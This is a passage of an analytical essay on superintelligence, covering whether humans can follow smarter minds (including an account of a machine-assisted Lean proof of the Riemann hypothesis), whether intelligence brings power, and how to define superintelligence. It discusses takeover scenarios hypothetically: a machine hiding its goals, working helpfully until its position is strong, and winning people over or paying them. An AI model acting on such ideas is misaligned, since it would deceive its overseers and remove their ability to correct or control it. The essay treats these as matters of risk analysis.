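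Hanson and Naam are right that we have something apes lack, and no future machine can take it away. But we could say only very general things about the Matrioshka brain. If we know a printing press can print at most ten million pages a year, we know something true about every book it will print, but not what any of them are about. Likewise, we can't tell from Naam's limits what such a brain would think or want.

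Naam also believes that *Homo sapiens* before symbolic thought couldn't have understood our lives at all, and that we can understand the world ten million years from now far better than they could have understood ours. This is harder to accept, because we can't list the concepts we lack, and neither could they. But if early humans lacked only teaching, as Vinding thinks, a machine might be able to teach us its new concepts too.

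### Predicting the result without the moves

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* that our models of the future stop working once there are minds greater than ours. He had met this problem in his own fiction. After selling a story about a chimpanzee with artificially raised intelligence, he tried something similar with a human, but the editor John W. Campbell rejected it and told him that nobody could write that story. An author can make a character quicker than himself by spending a week on a reply that the character gives at once, but he can't give the character a better plan than any he can think of.

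Anyone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player could play those moves and would then be just as strong. So we should expect to be unable to predict a smarter mind's particular actions, even if it is only slightly smarter than us.

Yudkowsky pointed out in essays from 2008 that we can predict the result of someone's actions even when we can't predict the actions themselves. If Magnus Carlsen plays an amateur, the audience doesn't know what his twentieth move will be but knows he will win. When a friend drives us to the airport through a city we don't know, we can't predict the turns but expect to end up at the airport.

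Yudkowsky also explains that the audience can expect Carlsen's moves to be good even when it can't predict them. Suppose an amateur estimates the probability of every move Carlsen might make, as accurately as someone at his level can, and a second opponent picks moves at random using exactly those probabilities. Before each move, the amateur expects the same from both opponents. But he has a fair chance against the random opponent and none against Carlsen, because Carlsen's surprising moves are nearly always good.

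We can predict results this way only if we know what the other mind is trying to achieve. The rules of chess define winning, and our friend has told us where we are going. If we didn't know the driver's destination, we could predict only that the car would get there. We would be in the same position with a superintelligence whose goals we didn't know or had misunderstood. Apes can work out simple human goals, such as reaching for a cup, but not the goal of selling timber in another country, which affects gorillas far more. We should do better than apes at guessing a machine's goals, because we can at least conceive of goals we don't share, but a clever enough machine could hide its goals from us.

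### Following the reasoning

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that every kind of mind has limits. A mind is *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to understand that theory. A monkey, for example, can't grasp the concept of an electron. Since our brains evolved too, McGinn saw no reason to think we are exempt from such limits. His own example was how the brain produces consciousness, which he thought has a natural explanation that we will never understand.

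Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, wasn't persuaded by McGinn's comparison with monkeys. He pointed out that a monkey can't understand even a question about electrons, let alone the answer, whereas people have no trouble asking how the brain produces consciousness. This is a good reply to McGinn's example, but it doesn't show that we can understand everything. There could be questions that we can't even ask, and we would have as little sign of them as monkeys have of electrons.

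A smarter machine would make McGinn's idea easier to test. Suppose a machine used a new theory to predict the results of experiments, and the best physicists couldn't learn the theory after years of patient teaching. That would be strong evidence that the theory was beyond our understanding.

The physicist David Deutsch thinks no mind could be beyond our understanding. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people universal explainers, able to understand anything that any being can explain. He argues that, with enough time and memory, one computer can run any program that another can, and that a person with enough paper can do the same. If another mind understood something we couldn't, the difference would therefore have to lie in speed or memory, and we can add to both by using machines. Deutsch thinks that claiming some things are beyond us amounts to claiming that part of the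 world has no explanation, which he regards as belief in the supernatural. If he is right, there can be no *quality superintelligence* in Bostrom's sense, only faster minds with more memory.

The fact about computers doesn't establish this much, because someone who worked through a chess engine's program with pencil and paper would eventually find the engine's moves without knowing why they were good. So Deutsch also has to assume that people can create and grasp any explanation, which nobody has proved. The best evidence for this assumption is that people understand subjects, like quantum physics, that are far from anything our ancestors needed to know.

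Even if Deutsch is right, universality places no limit on how long understanding takes. Someone who spent one minute on each line of an argument, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would get through 120,000 lines a year. An argument of 17 million lines would take 142 years, so in practice it would be closed to any one person. If 142 people shared the work, they would finish in a year, but none of them would have followed the whole argument.

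There isn't always a shorter argument. Logicians have proved that, whatever set of axioms we choose for mathematics, some short statements have only enormously long proofs. Besides needing enough time, a person has to hold the parts of an argument in mind together to see how they fit, and people can attend to only a handful of things at once. Notes help, but only if someone can divide the argument into parts small enough to think about.

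A defender of Deutsch can answer that we still differ greatly from apes. More time wouldn't help a monkey understand electrons, while people with more time, better notes and shorter proofs would keep making progress. How much this matters in practice depends on whether anyone can find the shorter proofs.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 this happened with the *Riemann hypothesis*, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, making up 25% of the numbers up to 100 but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann found a way to estimate how many primes there are below any given number, and the hypothesis implies that his estimate is never far wrong.

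Experts did not predict that a machine would help prove the Riemann hypothesis so soon. In October 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that the problem was still out of AI's reach, and that people and AI together might make further progress on it around 2050, as the neuroscientist Tony Zador recounts in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. Five weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

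Alpöge himself could follow only part of it. In the note that accompanied the proof, Alpöge explains that he had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and that he guided Claude to the right version of the full problem. After that, Claude "far outpaced" him. He admits that he was releasing a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and that his summary of the parts Claude understood better "might make zero sense". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one doesn't fully understand, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

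Everyone else could follow even less. Alpöge said that a written version came to about 60,000 pages, and admitted that his earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

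Yet within a day mathematicians knew that it was true. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times) explains that a small program, the *kernel*, confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a machine running 64 threads.

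The checkers confirm only that the code proves its final statement, not that this statement is the Riemann Hypothesis. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore compared the statement with the standard version in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, which experts had already vetted. The definition is a couple of lines long, so a mathematician who knows the notation can read it. On 21 November, people could check the result with great confidence and describe the general strategy, but nobody could follow the whole argument.

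The shorter version came on 25 November, from Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude. Claude wrote all the code and the people mostly gave directions, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Outsiders had already tried deleting everything that the final theorem didn't use, but this removed at most 8% of the code. Sernau instead expanded all the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications across the whole of it, and then packed it up again. Some parts needed completely new arguments. The team released one version for brevity and another for readability. At one minute a line, the reading times would be:

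| Version | Lines of code | Time to read |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 17 million | 142 years |
| Readable version, 25 November | 300,000 | 2.5 years |
| Compact version, 25 November | 76,000 | 7.6 months |

The last figure is too optimistic, because shorter code has more in each line. At the time of ITHome's report, no mathematician had read the whole new version. As Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) points out, less code doesn't make a proof easy to understand.

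Other people worked on explaining the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to a 265-page guide that he wrote with the help of three AI systems. The guide is meant to use the language of ordinary number theory, but it relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. By 22 November, a reader could follow the outline but had to trust the machine check for the rest.

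Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarises Rubinstein's account in fifteen steps. One of the central ideas is to construct mathematical objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. For example, any whole number divisible by 1,000 is either zero or at least 1,000 in size, so if we can show that it is smaller than that, it must be zero. Root.cz also mentions attempts to write out the entire proof, at 1,687 and 1,155 pages, though AI did much of the work and nobody had yet independently reviewed the whole of either text.

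A team in Zagreb also used AI to turn the code into a readable article within days. Its leader, Siniša Slijepčević, said in srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* that they had also given the proof a much clearer logical structure. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a note that reduces the core of the argument to six pages, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). No one could follow the argument at first, but within two weeks a specialist could learn its main idea in an afternoon. Following every step would still take far longer.

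Deutsch would expect this. Mathematicians couldn't follow the first version of the proof because it was too long, and they made progress by using computers. Zador reports that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares Claude's method to that of Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov by searching much deeper than a person can.

But Claude learned from human writing, so it isn't surprising that it reasoned with human concepts. A system that learned mathematics with no human examples, as AlphaZero learned chess, would be a harder test of whether we can follow any mind. People understood the proof better each week partly because nobody was adding to it. Alpöge and Claude found it in about six weeks, less than a thousandth of the 142 years needed to read the original. If a machine kept producing proofs at that rate, its readers would fall further behind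 every day.

### Why mathematics is a favourable case

It is often much easier to check a mathematical result than to find it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 7,387 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 times 89 works. We can check whether a proof in Lean is correct even if a hostile machine wrote it. The Lean community ran its checks on an exported copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't have interfered.

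Outside mathematics, we seldom have such a check. If a machine designs a medicine, we have to give it to people and wait, and a two-year trial will miss a harmful effect that takes twenty years to appear. If the machine recommends an economic policy, we can't rerun the same decade without it. We would still be better off than the vaccinated chimpanzee, since we know how to run controlled trials and estimate how many illnesses a treatment prevented. But a trial would reveal only the effects we had thought to measure.

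The goal is also much clearer in mathematics. James Maynard of Oxford, quoted by Off the Kuff, warned that you have to make sure a Lean check proves "the thing that you want it to be proving". For the Riemann hypothesis, experts could do that by reading a short definition. Nobody can define in a few lines what it means to run a hospital well or keep a country safe, so a machine could meet every condition we listed and still do something we would have rejected if we had understood it.

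Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that the skill behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. In that case machines would surpass us mainly where we can check their work. If the skill does extend further, we'll meet equally long reasoning in fields where no proof checker can confirm it, and we may need other machines to explain it to us. Lean can check that a shortened proof is still valid, but no program can yet check that a six-page explanation gives the real reason the theorem is true, so mathematicians still have to read both the explanation and the proof.

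## How much power does greater intelligence bring?

The last step of the gorilla problem, from being smarter to being in charge, depends on a link between intelligence and *power*, the ability to change one's surroundings as one wants. By the end of November 2026, Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis with an argument that nobody could follow in full, and this gave it no more control over people than it had before.

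Experts disagree about how much power greater intelligence brings. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), by Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and colleagues, sorts their views into three groups. The first group expects that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will be able to neutralise everyone else's defences easily. The second expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence, and then to die out or permanently lose its influence. The third expects AI to do a large share of today's human work but to transform the world far less than the other two groups expect. Only the first two views assume that enough intelligence brings enormous power.

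### People who have AI too

Narayanan and Kapoor belong near the third group. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its largest effects to take decades. They reject treating AI as a separate species. They think intelligence is the wrong thing to compare, because the effects of AI depend on power, and humans owe their power to technology. For example, a person with a bulldozer can move far more earth than an equally intelligent person with a spade.

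From this they conclude that there is no useful sense in which AI is "more intelligent than people acting ...". Every improvement in AI would then also strengthen the people who use it. Gorillas, by contrast, couldn't put early humans to work for them.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply written in 2026, objects that this is true only because we always count the AI's abilities as part of the human team, which means no AI can ever be ahead of the team. The reply also points to chess. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov promoted games in which a person and a computer play as partners. For years he argued that such pairs beat the best computer playing alone, but since about 2013 the person has added nothing to the computer's play.

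Narayanan and Kapoor know this history, but they think that chess is unusual because it rewards speed and that few real tasks leave people so far behind. The reply's best counterexample is predicting the shape of a protein, which isn't a matter of speed. Accuracy had levelled off at about 40% before the program AlphaFold reached about 90%.

Both sides fail to distinguish two things a person might contribute to such a team, skill and authority. Someone who plays every move a chess engine suggests adds no skill, but can still resign or change engines. The owner of a shop may do whatever her accounting software recommends and still own the shop. So the loss of the human's role in chess doesn't show that people would lose control. But authority is less useful to someone who can't tell good advice from bad. If the owner never understood the accounts, anyone who controlled the software could ruin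 her.

The reply also accepts the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's point that the most powerful people in the world aren't the cleverest, but argues that they benefit from others' intelligence by hiring the cleverest people. On this account, intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient, and AI systems could hire people too.

### Bottlenecks

The slogan that intelligence isn't power is still in use, as in the title of Klein's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), an October interview with Narayanan in The New York Times. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now emphasise how fast people and organisations can change, which they think will set the pace. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research.

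Their example is medicine. AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They treat this delay as the start of the analysis and want to know how to make trials quicker. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to adapt to them.

A bottleneck that people can widen limits an AI's power only until they choose to widen it. The AI Futures Project expects a superintelligence to help by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. It also argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious, set the speed of adoption. Hospitals were slow to buy software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but one study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their employers having officially adopted it. The users who matter most in the group's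 forecasts are AI companies, governments and armies.

In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan applies the point about bottlenecks to AI's good and bad effects alike. That seems hasty. A company must wait for a regulator to approve a new medicine, but a poisoner won't wait for approval. Rules and professional habits slow those who respect them, so they are a better reason to expect slow benefits than slow harm. The obstacles that would also slow a hostile AI are physical, such as the time it takes to build a factory.

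### One genius against a whole society

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, also challenges the link between intelligence and power by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may spend all day getting a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Almost all of Bob's advantage comes from inherited knowledge and from the banks, trade and communications that let millions of people work together.

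So a machine that is only as clever as a person probably wouldn't do much better by itself than Alice. Grace describes the value of human-level intelligence without a society as "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

But an AI that has read much of what people have written starts out closer to Bob than to Alice. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than us at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating with one another. She concedes that, if so, the usual argument may still hold despite her correction.

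Grace's point about scale is harder to answer. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century, working on it. She infers that something somewhat smarter than a person won't make better weapons than a hundred thousand people can, and that anyone who expects it to is comparing it with the wrong thing. Much of the project's work also wasn't thinking, and around 90% of the money went on building plants and producing nuclear fuel.

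An AI needn't be a single mind, since people can copy it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives the example of a million von Neumanns working together at machine speed. Grace agrees that the total amount of thinking matters. She writes that AI systems probably couldn't take over the world if all of them together were slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilisations. What matters then is how much of the world's thinking AI does, and how much of that thinking serves the AI's own aims instead of its owners'.

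The other answer is that some achievements don't add up across people. Grace herself gives an example in a footnote. Suppose that several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 and none can solve a 10. Then humanity as a whole can't solve a 10 either, so the first machine that can is ahead of everyone put together, despite being only slightly better than the best person. The Riemann hypothesis looks like such a case, since mathematicians had been trying to solve it for more than 160 years. Building a nuclear bomb is different because it also takes physical work, such as mining uranium.

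Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that her objections have answers in existing work or disappear if we slightly change the argument for AI x-risk. They are right about her objection concerning scale. That objection defeats the claim that one machine a little smarter than us would quickly overpower everyone, but it does little to weaken the claim that many much smarter machines could.

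### Do clever people end up in charge?

Grace also doubts that intelligence reliably beats other advantages, such as money, allies, a good reputation and legal rights. Elephants, for example, are cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. MENSA, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world", and elected politicians are only a little cleverer than their voters.

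The elephant example is weak, because elephants would gain nothing from ruling gnats. The human evidence is better, but it comes from people who live under the same laws. A clever citizen can't take what a less clever one owns, and both can buy the same medicines and telephones. One reader of Grace's post adds that studies of income usually stop at an IQ of around 130, while the people who earn the most may be above that. The figures do show that higher test scores alone don't bring much power to someone who has one body, 24 hours in a day and a duty to obey the police. A machine with many copies wouldn't be limited to one body or 24 hours of work a day, and whether it had to obey the police would depend on us.

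Grace then asks for a theoretical reason to think that intelligence wins in the long run. Imagine that David controls much more than Charlotte, and that Charlotte is smarter. Why should her share grow? One possible reason is that she invests better. Let *r* be the ratio of David's resources to Charlotte's at the start, and let *c* and *d* be the fractions by which her resources and his grow each year. She catches up after

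$$t = \frac{\ln r}{\ln\left(\frac{1+c}{1+d}\right)}$$

years. If David starts with 99 times as much and his resources grow by 3% a year, which is about the pace of the world economy, Charlotte needs 70 years to catch up at 10% a year and 12 years at 50%. A higher rate of growth beats any head start eventually, but "eventually" may be a long time, and David will notice.

The calculation also assumes that Charlotte keeps what she earns. Grace points out that AI systems probably won't, because their owners will receive the money and the systems may have no right to hold property, sign contracts or vote. An AI could then do brilliant work for decades and own nothing. This obstacle is real, but it lasts only as long as people keep it in place.

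### Large organisations

A large company can design an aeroplane, which no individual can do. Grace applies the standard argument for AI risk to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from ours, nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals we would like, and they are much more capable than any individual. By the same reasoning, they should have taken control of the future. They do cause problems, but few people expect them to end the human race.

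She anticipates the replies that companies consist of people, aren't clever enough, or aren't coherent enough. She answers that anyone making the argument about AI must then say so and explain why AI is different.

The most important of these differences is that companies consist of people. Employees can refuse an order, leak a document or resign, and a company that harmed everyone would harm the staff and customers it depends on. An AI system that relied on other AI systems might have no one inside it who would object, and might come to need people much less. Companies are also limited in how clever they can be, because every idea has to occur to some employee. They get more done than one person could mainly by dividing up the work.

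The East India Company, a trading firm based in London, governed much of India with its own army until the British state took over in 1858. Most companies today don't do this because governments are stronger than they are. The comparison with corporations is therefore a good reason to believe that people can live with entities more capable than themselves, provided that something stronger keeps those entities in check.

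### Chess without a knight

The East India Company's wars, like Grace's examples, pitted skill against resources. Chess lets us measure one against the other. When players are unevenly matched, the stronger one can give *odds* by starting the game without one of their pieces.

In January 2016 the chess program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the best players in the world, and gave him small advantages such as an extra pawn. Komodo won one game and drew three. In April 2020 it played a match against the grandmaster David Smerdon, starting every game without one of its knights, and lost 5–1.

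The second result lets us estimate how many rating points a knight is worth. By the Elo formula, Smerdon's score of five out of six corresponds to a rating advantage of about 280 points. He was rated about 2500, so Komodo without a knight played like someone rated about 2220. With all its pieces, Komodo had a rating of around 3400 on computer lists. The knight was therefore worth nearly 1,200 points in that match, almost half the distance between a beginner and Carlsen. This estimate is rough, because six games are very few and computer ratings aren't strictly comparable with human ones.

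The rate also changes with the players and the conditions. Beginners often lose knights by accident, so an extra one helps them much less. Fast games favour the computer. Ordinary programs also choose moves as if the opponent will reply perfectly, which is a poor way to recover from a lost position. Enthusiasts have since trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play a piece short, and these steer towards positions that people find confusing. Without a knight, Leela has beaten grandmasters in fast games. To do this, it needed only a better model of human mistakes, not a deeper analysis of chess.

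In chess, skill also stops helping once a player is far enough behind. A perfect player with only a king left will lose to anyone who knows how to checkmate with a king and queen. A grandmaster who starts with an extra queen and has plenty of time should beat even a perfect player.

If the world worked like chess, people would have an advantage over an AI because they would start with nearly all the pieces. An AI owns no land, factories or weapons. People could also change the rules or stop the game, which no chess player can do. But the world differs from chess in ways that help the side with fewer pieces. Nobody knows all the legal moves, so a clever player can invent a piece that the other side has never seen. The players don't take turns, so a fast one can move many times while a slow one thinks. The game can also start without one side knowing, so a machine that meant to take power could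 work helpfully for years until its position was strong enough.

Most importantly, people can change sides, unlike chess pieces. The East India Company made most of its conquests with Indian soldiers. A machine that could win people over or pay them wouldn't need to match our resources, because it could use ours.

### Persuading people against their interests

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a nearly opposite prediction from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who expected superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence.

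Most experiments on persuasion don't show whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous, because they measure something easier. In a set of tests that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, some participants only had to report whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI, and others were asked to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway.

The evidence from 2025 is mixed by this standard. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a controlled study in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates when it had personal information about its opponent. But the people were ordinary participants, not trained persuaders, and the subjects had nothing to lose by changing their minds. A study led by Philipp Schoenegger found a result closer to the prediction. Participants earned money for right answers on a quiz, while a person or a language model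 tried to steer them towards a particular answer, sometimes a wrong one. The human persuaders also had a cash incentive. The model was better at steering people, including towards answers that cost them money.

That result goes against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but only for small stakes and for questions on which people weren't sure of the answer. Convincing someone of a wrong fact is much easier than convincing them to hand over their savings. Researchers can't ethically run the experiment that would settle the matter.

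*AI is Not Normal Technology* also lists real cases, including suicides after long conversations with chatbots and a man who talked to one before he set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II. These cases show that people sometimes talk to an AI before such acts, but not that the AI caused them. They are even weaker evidence that an AI could get a particular person to do a particular thing.

A machine may not need that ability. If a request works on only one person in 100,000, a trained persuader who talks to ten people a day would take about 27 years to find one. An AI that talks to a hundred million people a day would find a thousand daily. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about each conversation, they could be wrong about the total effect.

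People also hand power to AI without being persuaded, because it is convenient. The American armed forces already use AI widely. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, February 2026) argues that some advanced AI systems are no longer just tools, and that policies which treat them as products, platforms or infrastructure miss this. The two camps are closer on this question than their essays suggest. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) recommends that nobody let AI control critical systems by itself.

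### Predicting elections

Narayanan and Kapoor likewise don't expect AI to be meaningfully better than trained people at predicting events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple software. This is because they think politics contains a great deal of *irreducible error*, meaning chance that no amount of thinking removes, and that people already predict almost as well as this chance allows.

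The usual measure of forecasts, the *Brier score*, shows what they mean. For each question, we take the probability that the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and square the result. Lower scores are better. If an event really has probability *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The forecaster can shrink only the second part. If a candidate really has a 70% chance of winning, a forecast of 50% has an expected score of 0.25, a forecast of 60% has 0.22, and a forecast of 70% has 0.21. Even a superintelligence could not do better than 0.21 on average unless it learned something that made the outcome less uncertain.

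The Forecasting Research Institute compares language models with the public and with *superforecasters*, people selected for their unusually accurate past predictions. In October 2025, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101, where lower is better. Models had already overtaken the typical member of the public, and the institute projected that they would match the superforecasters in late 2026. By spring 2026, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the gap was still about 20%, or roughly a year of progress, and the projected date had moved to mid-2027.

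Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held up so far, but models are catching up with people. The prediction would fail only if models became clearly better than people, and whether they can depends on the best possible score on these questions. If that score is 0.075, people are already nearly perfect and there is little room to improve. If it is 0.03, most of the possible improvement is still ahead. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. The questions also cover far more than politics, so the best possible score for elections could be different.

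The AI Futures Project accepts that forecasting is one of the better examples of a skill near its limit, but sees no reason why that limit should be what people can do today. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed to be at the limit. Then Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who began to study forecasting in the 1980s, found the superforecasters, and later researchers found that combining many people's forecasts with good weights did better still. Similarly, the best performer in a village loses to the best in a city, who loses to the best in the world. This is a good argument against treating the current record as the limit, but it doesn't show how much improvement remains, because each gain could be smaller than the one before.

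### Weather, trials and factories

Some systems, such as the weather, are hard to predict because small errors in what we know about them grow. Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, today's measurements are wrong by 0.1 degrees, and a forecast is useless once it is wrong by 3.2 degrees. The error reaches that size after five doublings, so the forecast is good for ten days. Measurements a thousand times as accurate would allow about ten more doublings, which add only twenty days. In the real atmosphere the gain would be smaller, since very small errors grow faster, and meteorologists generally put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks. Grace doubts that AI could predict the weather much further ahead than people can.

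If politics and markets behave in a similar way, a long and complicated plan would go wrong for a superintelligence too. But people build roofs without knowing when it will rain, and a clever agent could likewise choose plans that work whatever happens, keep reserves, and adjust as it goes. Unpredictability limits how far ahead a machine can forecast much more than how well it can react.

Experiments set another limit, because faster thinking speeds up only the thinking part of the work. If developing a drug takes two years of thought and eight years of trials, a machine that thinks a thousand times as fast would finish the thinking in less than a day. The trials would still take eight years, so the whole project would be only 1.25 times as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar contrast between AlphaZero, which mastered chess in hours, and self-driving cars, which needed more than two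 decades because mistakes on a real road are dangerous.

The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some of them after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so the two decades weren't inevitable. Current AI needs much more experience than a person does, but future AI may not. Teenagers do have a head start, because they have spent sixteen years learning to see and move before they begin driving. Still, the comparison shows that a well-prepared learner needs very little time on the road.

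Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments needed. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail, so a machine that could predict which ones would work would save far more time than one that only designed them faster. AlphaFold did something similar for proteins by predicting shapes that biologists previously had to work out in a laboratory, often over months. But AlphaFold learned from laboratory results, and no such collection of results exists for a truly new kind of drug or weapon. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* discusses the obstacles to testing drugs on computers.

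Some things are already nearly as good as they can be. Grace thinks the fork, for example, has about 95% of the value a fork could have, so no genius can make one twice as useful. Improving other things usually takes materials and energy. A machine that designed a perfect power station in a second would still need steel, concrete, land and people or robots to build it, and until it had some of these it would have to buy its electricity from us.

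## How much smarter than humans must a superintelligence be?

How well a machine could work around limits like these depends on how far ahead of us it is. Good only required an ultraintelligent machine to "far surpass" everyone, and Chalmers measured the distance with a mouse. Most newer definitions leave animals out and describe the gap by naming the people a machine must outperform. Four questions help to compare them:

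- **Whom** does the machine have to beat? It could be one person, the best person or a large group, and they may or may not have modern tools.
- At **which tasks** must it beat them?
- By **what margin**?
- In **what time**, or at what cost?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) defines superintelligence as systems that are "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks". This roughly settles which tasks count, but not which humans to compare the systems with, how much "vastly" is, or how long the systems may take. For example, a translation program that is "better than people" might beat only a tourist with a phrasebook, or it might beat a professional translator who has a week and a shelf of dictionaries.

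### A research field working for ten years

Genewein and colleagues give much more specific definitions. They use *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, for a system about as good as the median person at most mental tasks. *Artificial superintelligence*, or ASI, has to outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than these experts in a tenth of the time or less.

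If 30,000 experts work for ten years, they do 300,000 years of work, and the machine has to improve on the result within a year. If a small team or one brilliant person would do better than the whole group, the machine has to beat them instead. Otherwise it could meet the standard for poetry by writing a better sonnet than a committee of 30,000 poets. The machine may consist of millions of copies, which count as one system.

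The date of the technology matters because people achieve more with better tools. In the AI Futures Project's baseball example, we can't be sure that Mark McGwire was a better player than Ty Cobb, who played decades earlier, but the group is certain that McGwire with steroids outperformed Cobb without them. If the experts could use any technology, they could match a superintelligence at every task by building one of their own. They couldn't do that in ten years with the technology of 2010. The fixed date also avoids Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that no AI is more intelligent than people who have AI's help, because these experts have only the AI of 2010.

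The disadvantage is that the bar stays fixed while people's tools keep improving. A machine that cleared the bar in 2040 might be only slightly ahead of the people of 2040, who would have to keep it under control.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a bar not tied to a date, which they called "human obsolescence". A system would meet it if it did virtually as well alone as with a large group of people helping. Chess engines seem to have met it at chess. They rejected this bar for general use, partly because it could be much higher than their own. They also thought it was misleading, since people would still have to use such a system to get results they find worthwhile.

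### A number of people and a length of time

Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, calls an AI system a *t-AGI* if it beats most experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*. A 1-second AGI is good at trivia and at recognising objects, a 1-hour AGI at exams and most office tasks, and a 1-month AGI at founding a company or making scientific discoveries. A 1-year AGI beats people at basically everything, because people can almost always divide longer projects into parts.

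Ngo extends his definition from individuals to groups. A *(t, n)-AGI* beats any group of *n* people who work together for time *t*. He typically thinks of a superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outdo all of humanity working together for a year. The definition doesn't limit how long the AI takes or how many copies it runs, because Ngo expects that a system able to do a task at all will usually need only a negligible share of the world's computing power.

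Eight billion people working for a year put in about 27,000 times as much labour as 30,000 experts working for ten. But Ngo's bar isn't higher in every respect, because some things take longer than a year however many people help. One reader gave as examples learning higher mathematics from scratch and becoming a surgeon. A machine could outdo all of humanity working for a year and still be unable to learn a new profession that takes a person five years.

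Another reader thought the scheme ignores the time experts have already spent. The physicist Edward Witten could answer some questions about string theory in one second because he has thought about the subject for many years, and no AI of 2023 could have answered them at all. The reader suggested comparing AI with someone who starts the task knowing only what is widely available on the internet. Ngo replied that it is unfair to test a system on the questions one expert has been studying. Both have a point, and "an expert with one hour" doesn't fully specify whom the machine must beat.

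### Twice the distance from the median to the best

In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the gap between an ASI and the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. The group still used this model for its forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

We can double a gap only if we can measure it. The group works out what share of people an AI outperforms at a task, and then how many standard deviations above the median a person of that rank would be on a bell curve. If *s* is this number, an ASI has to satisfy

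$$s_{\text{ASI}} - s_{\text{best}} = 2\,(s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{median}})$$

The median is at zero, so an ASI is three times as far above it as the best human is. Suppose the best human at some task is one in a million, which is about 4.75 standard deviations above the median. An ASI then has to be about 14.3 standard deviations above the median, a level that one person in 10<sup>46</sup> would reach.

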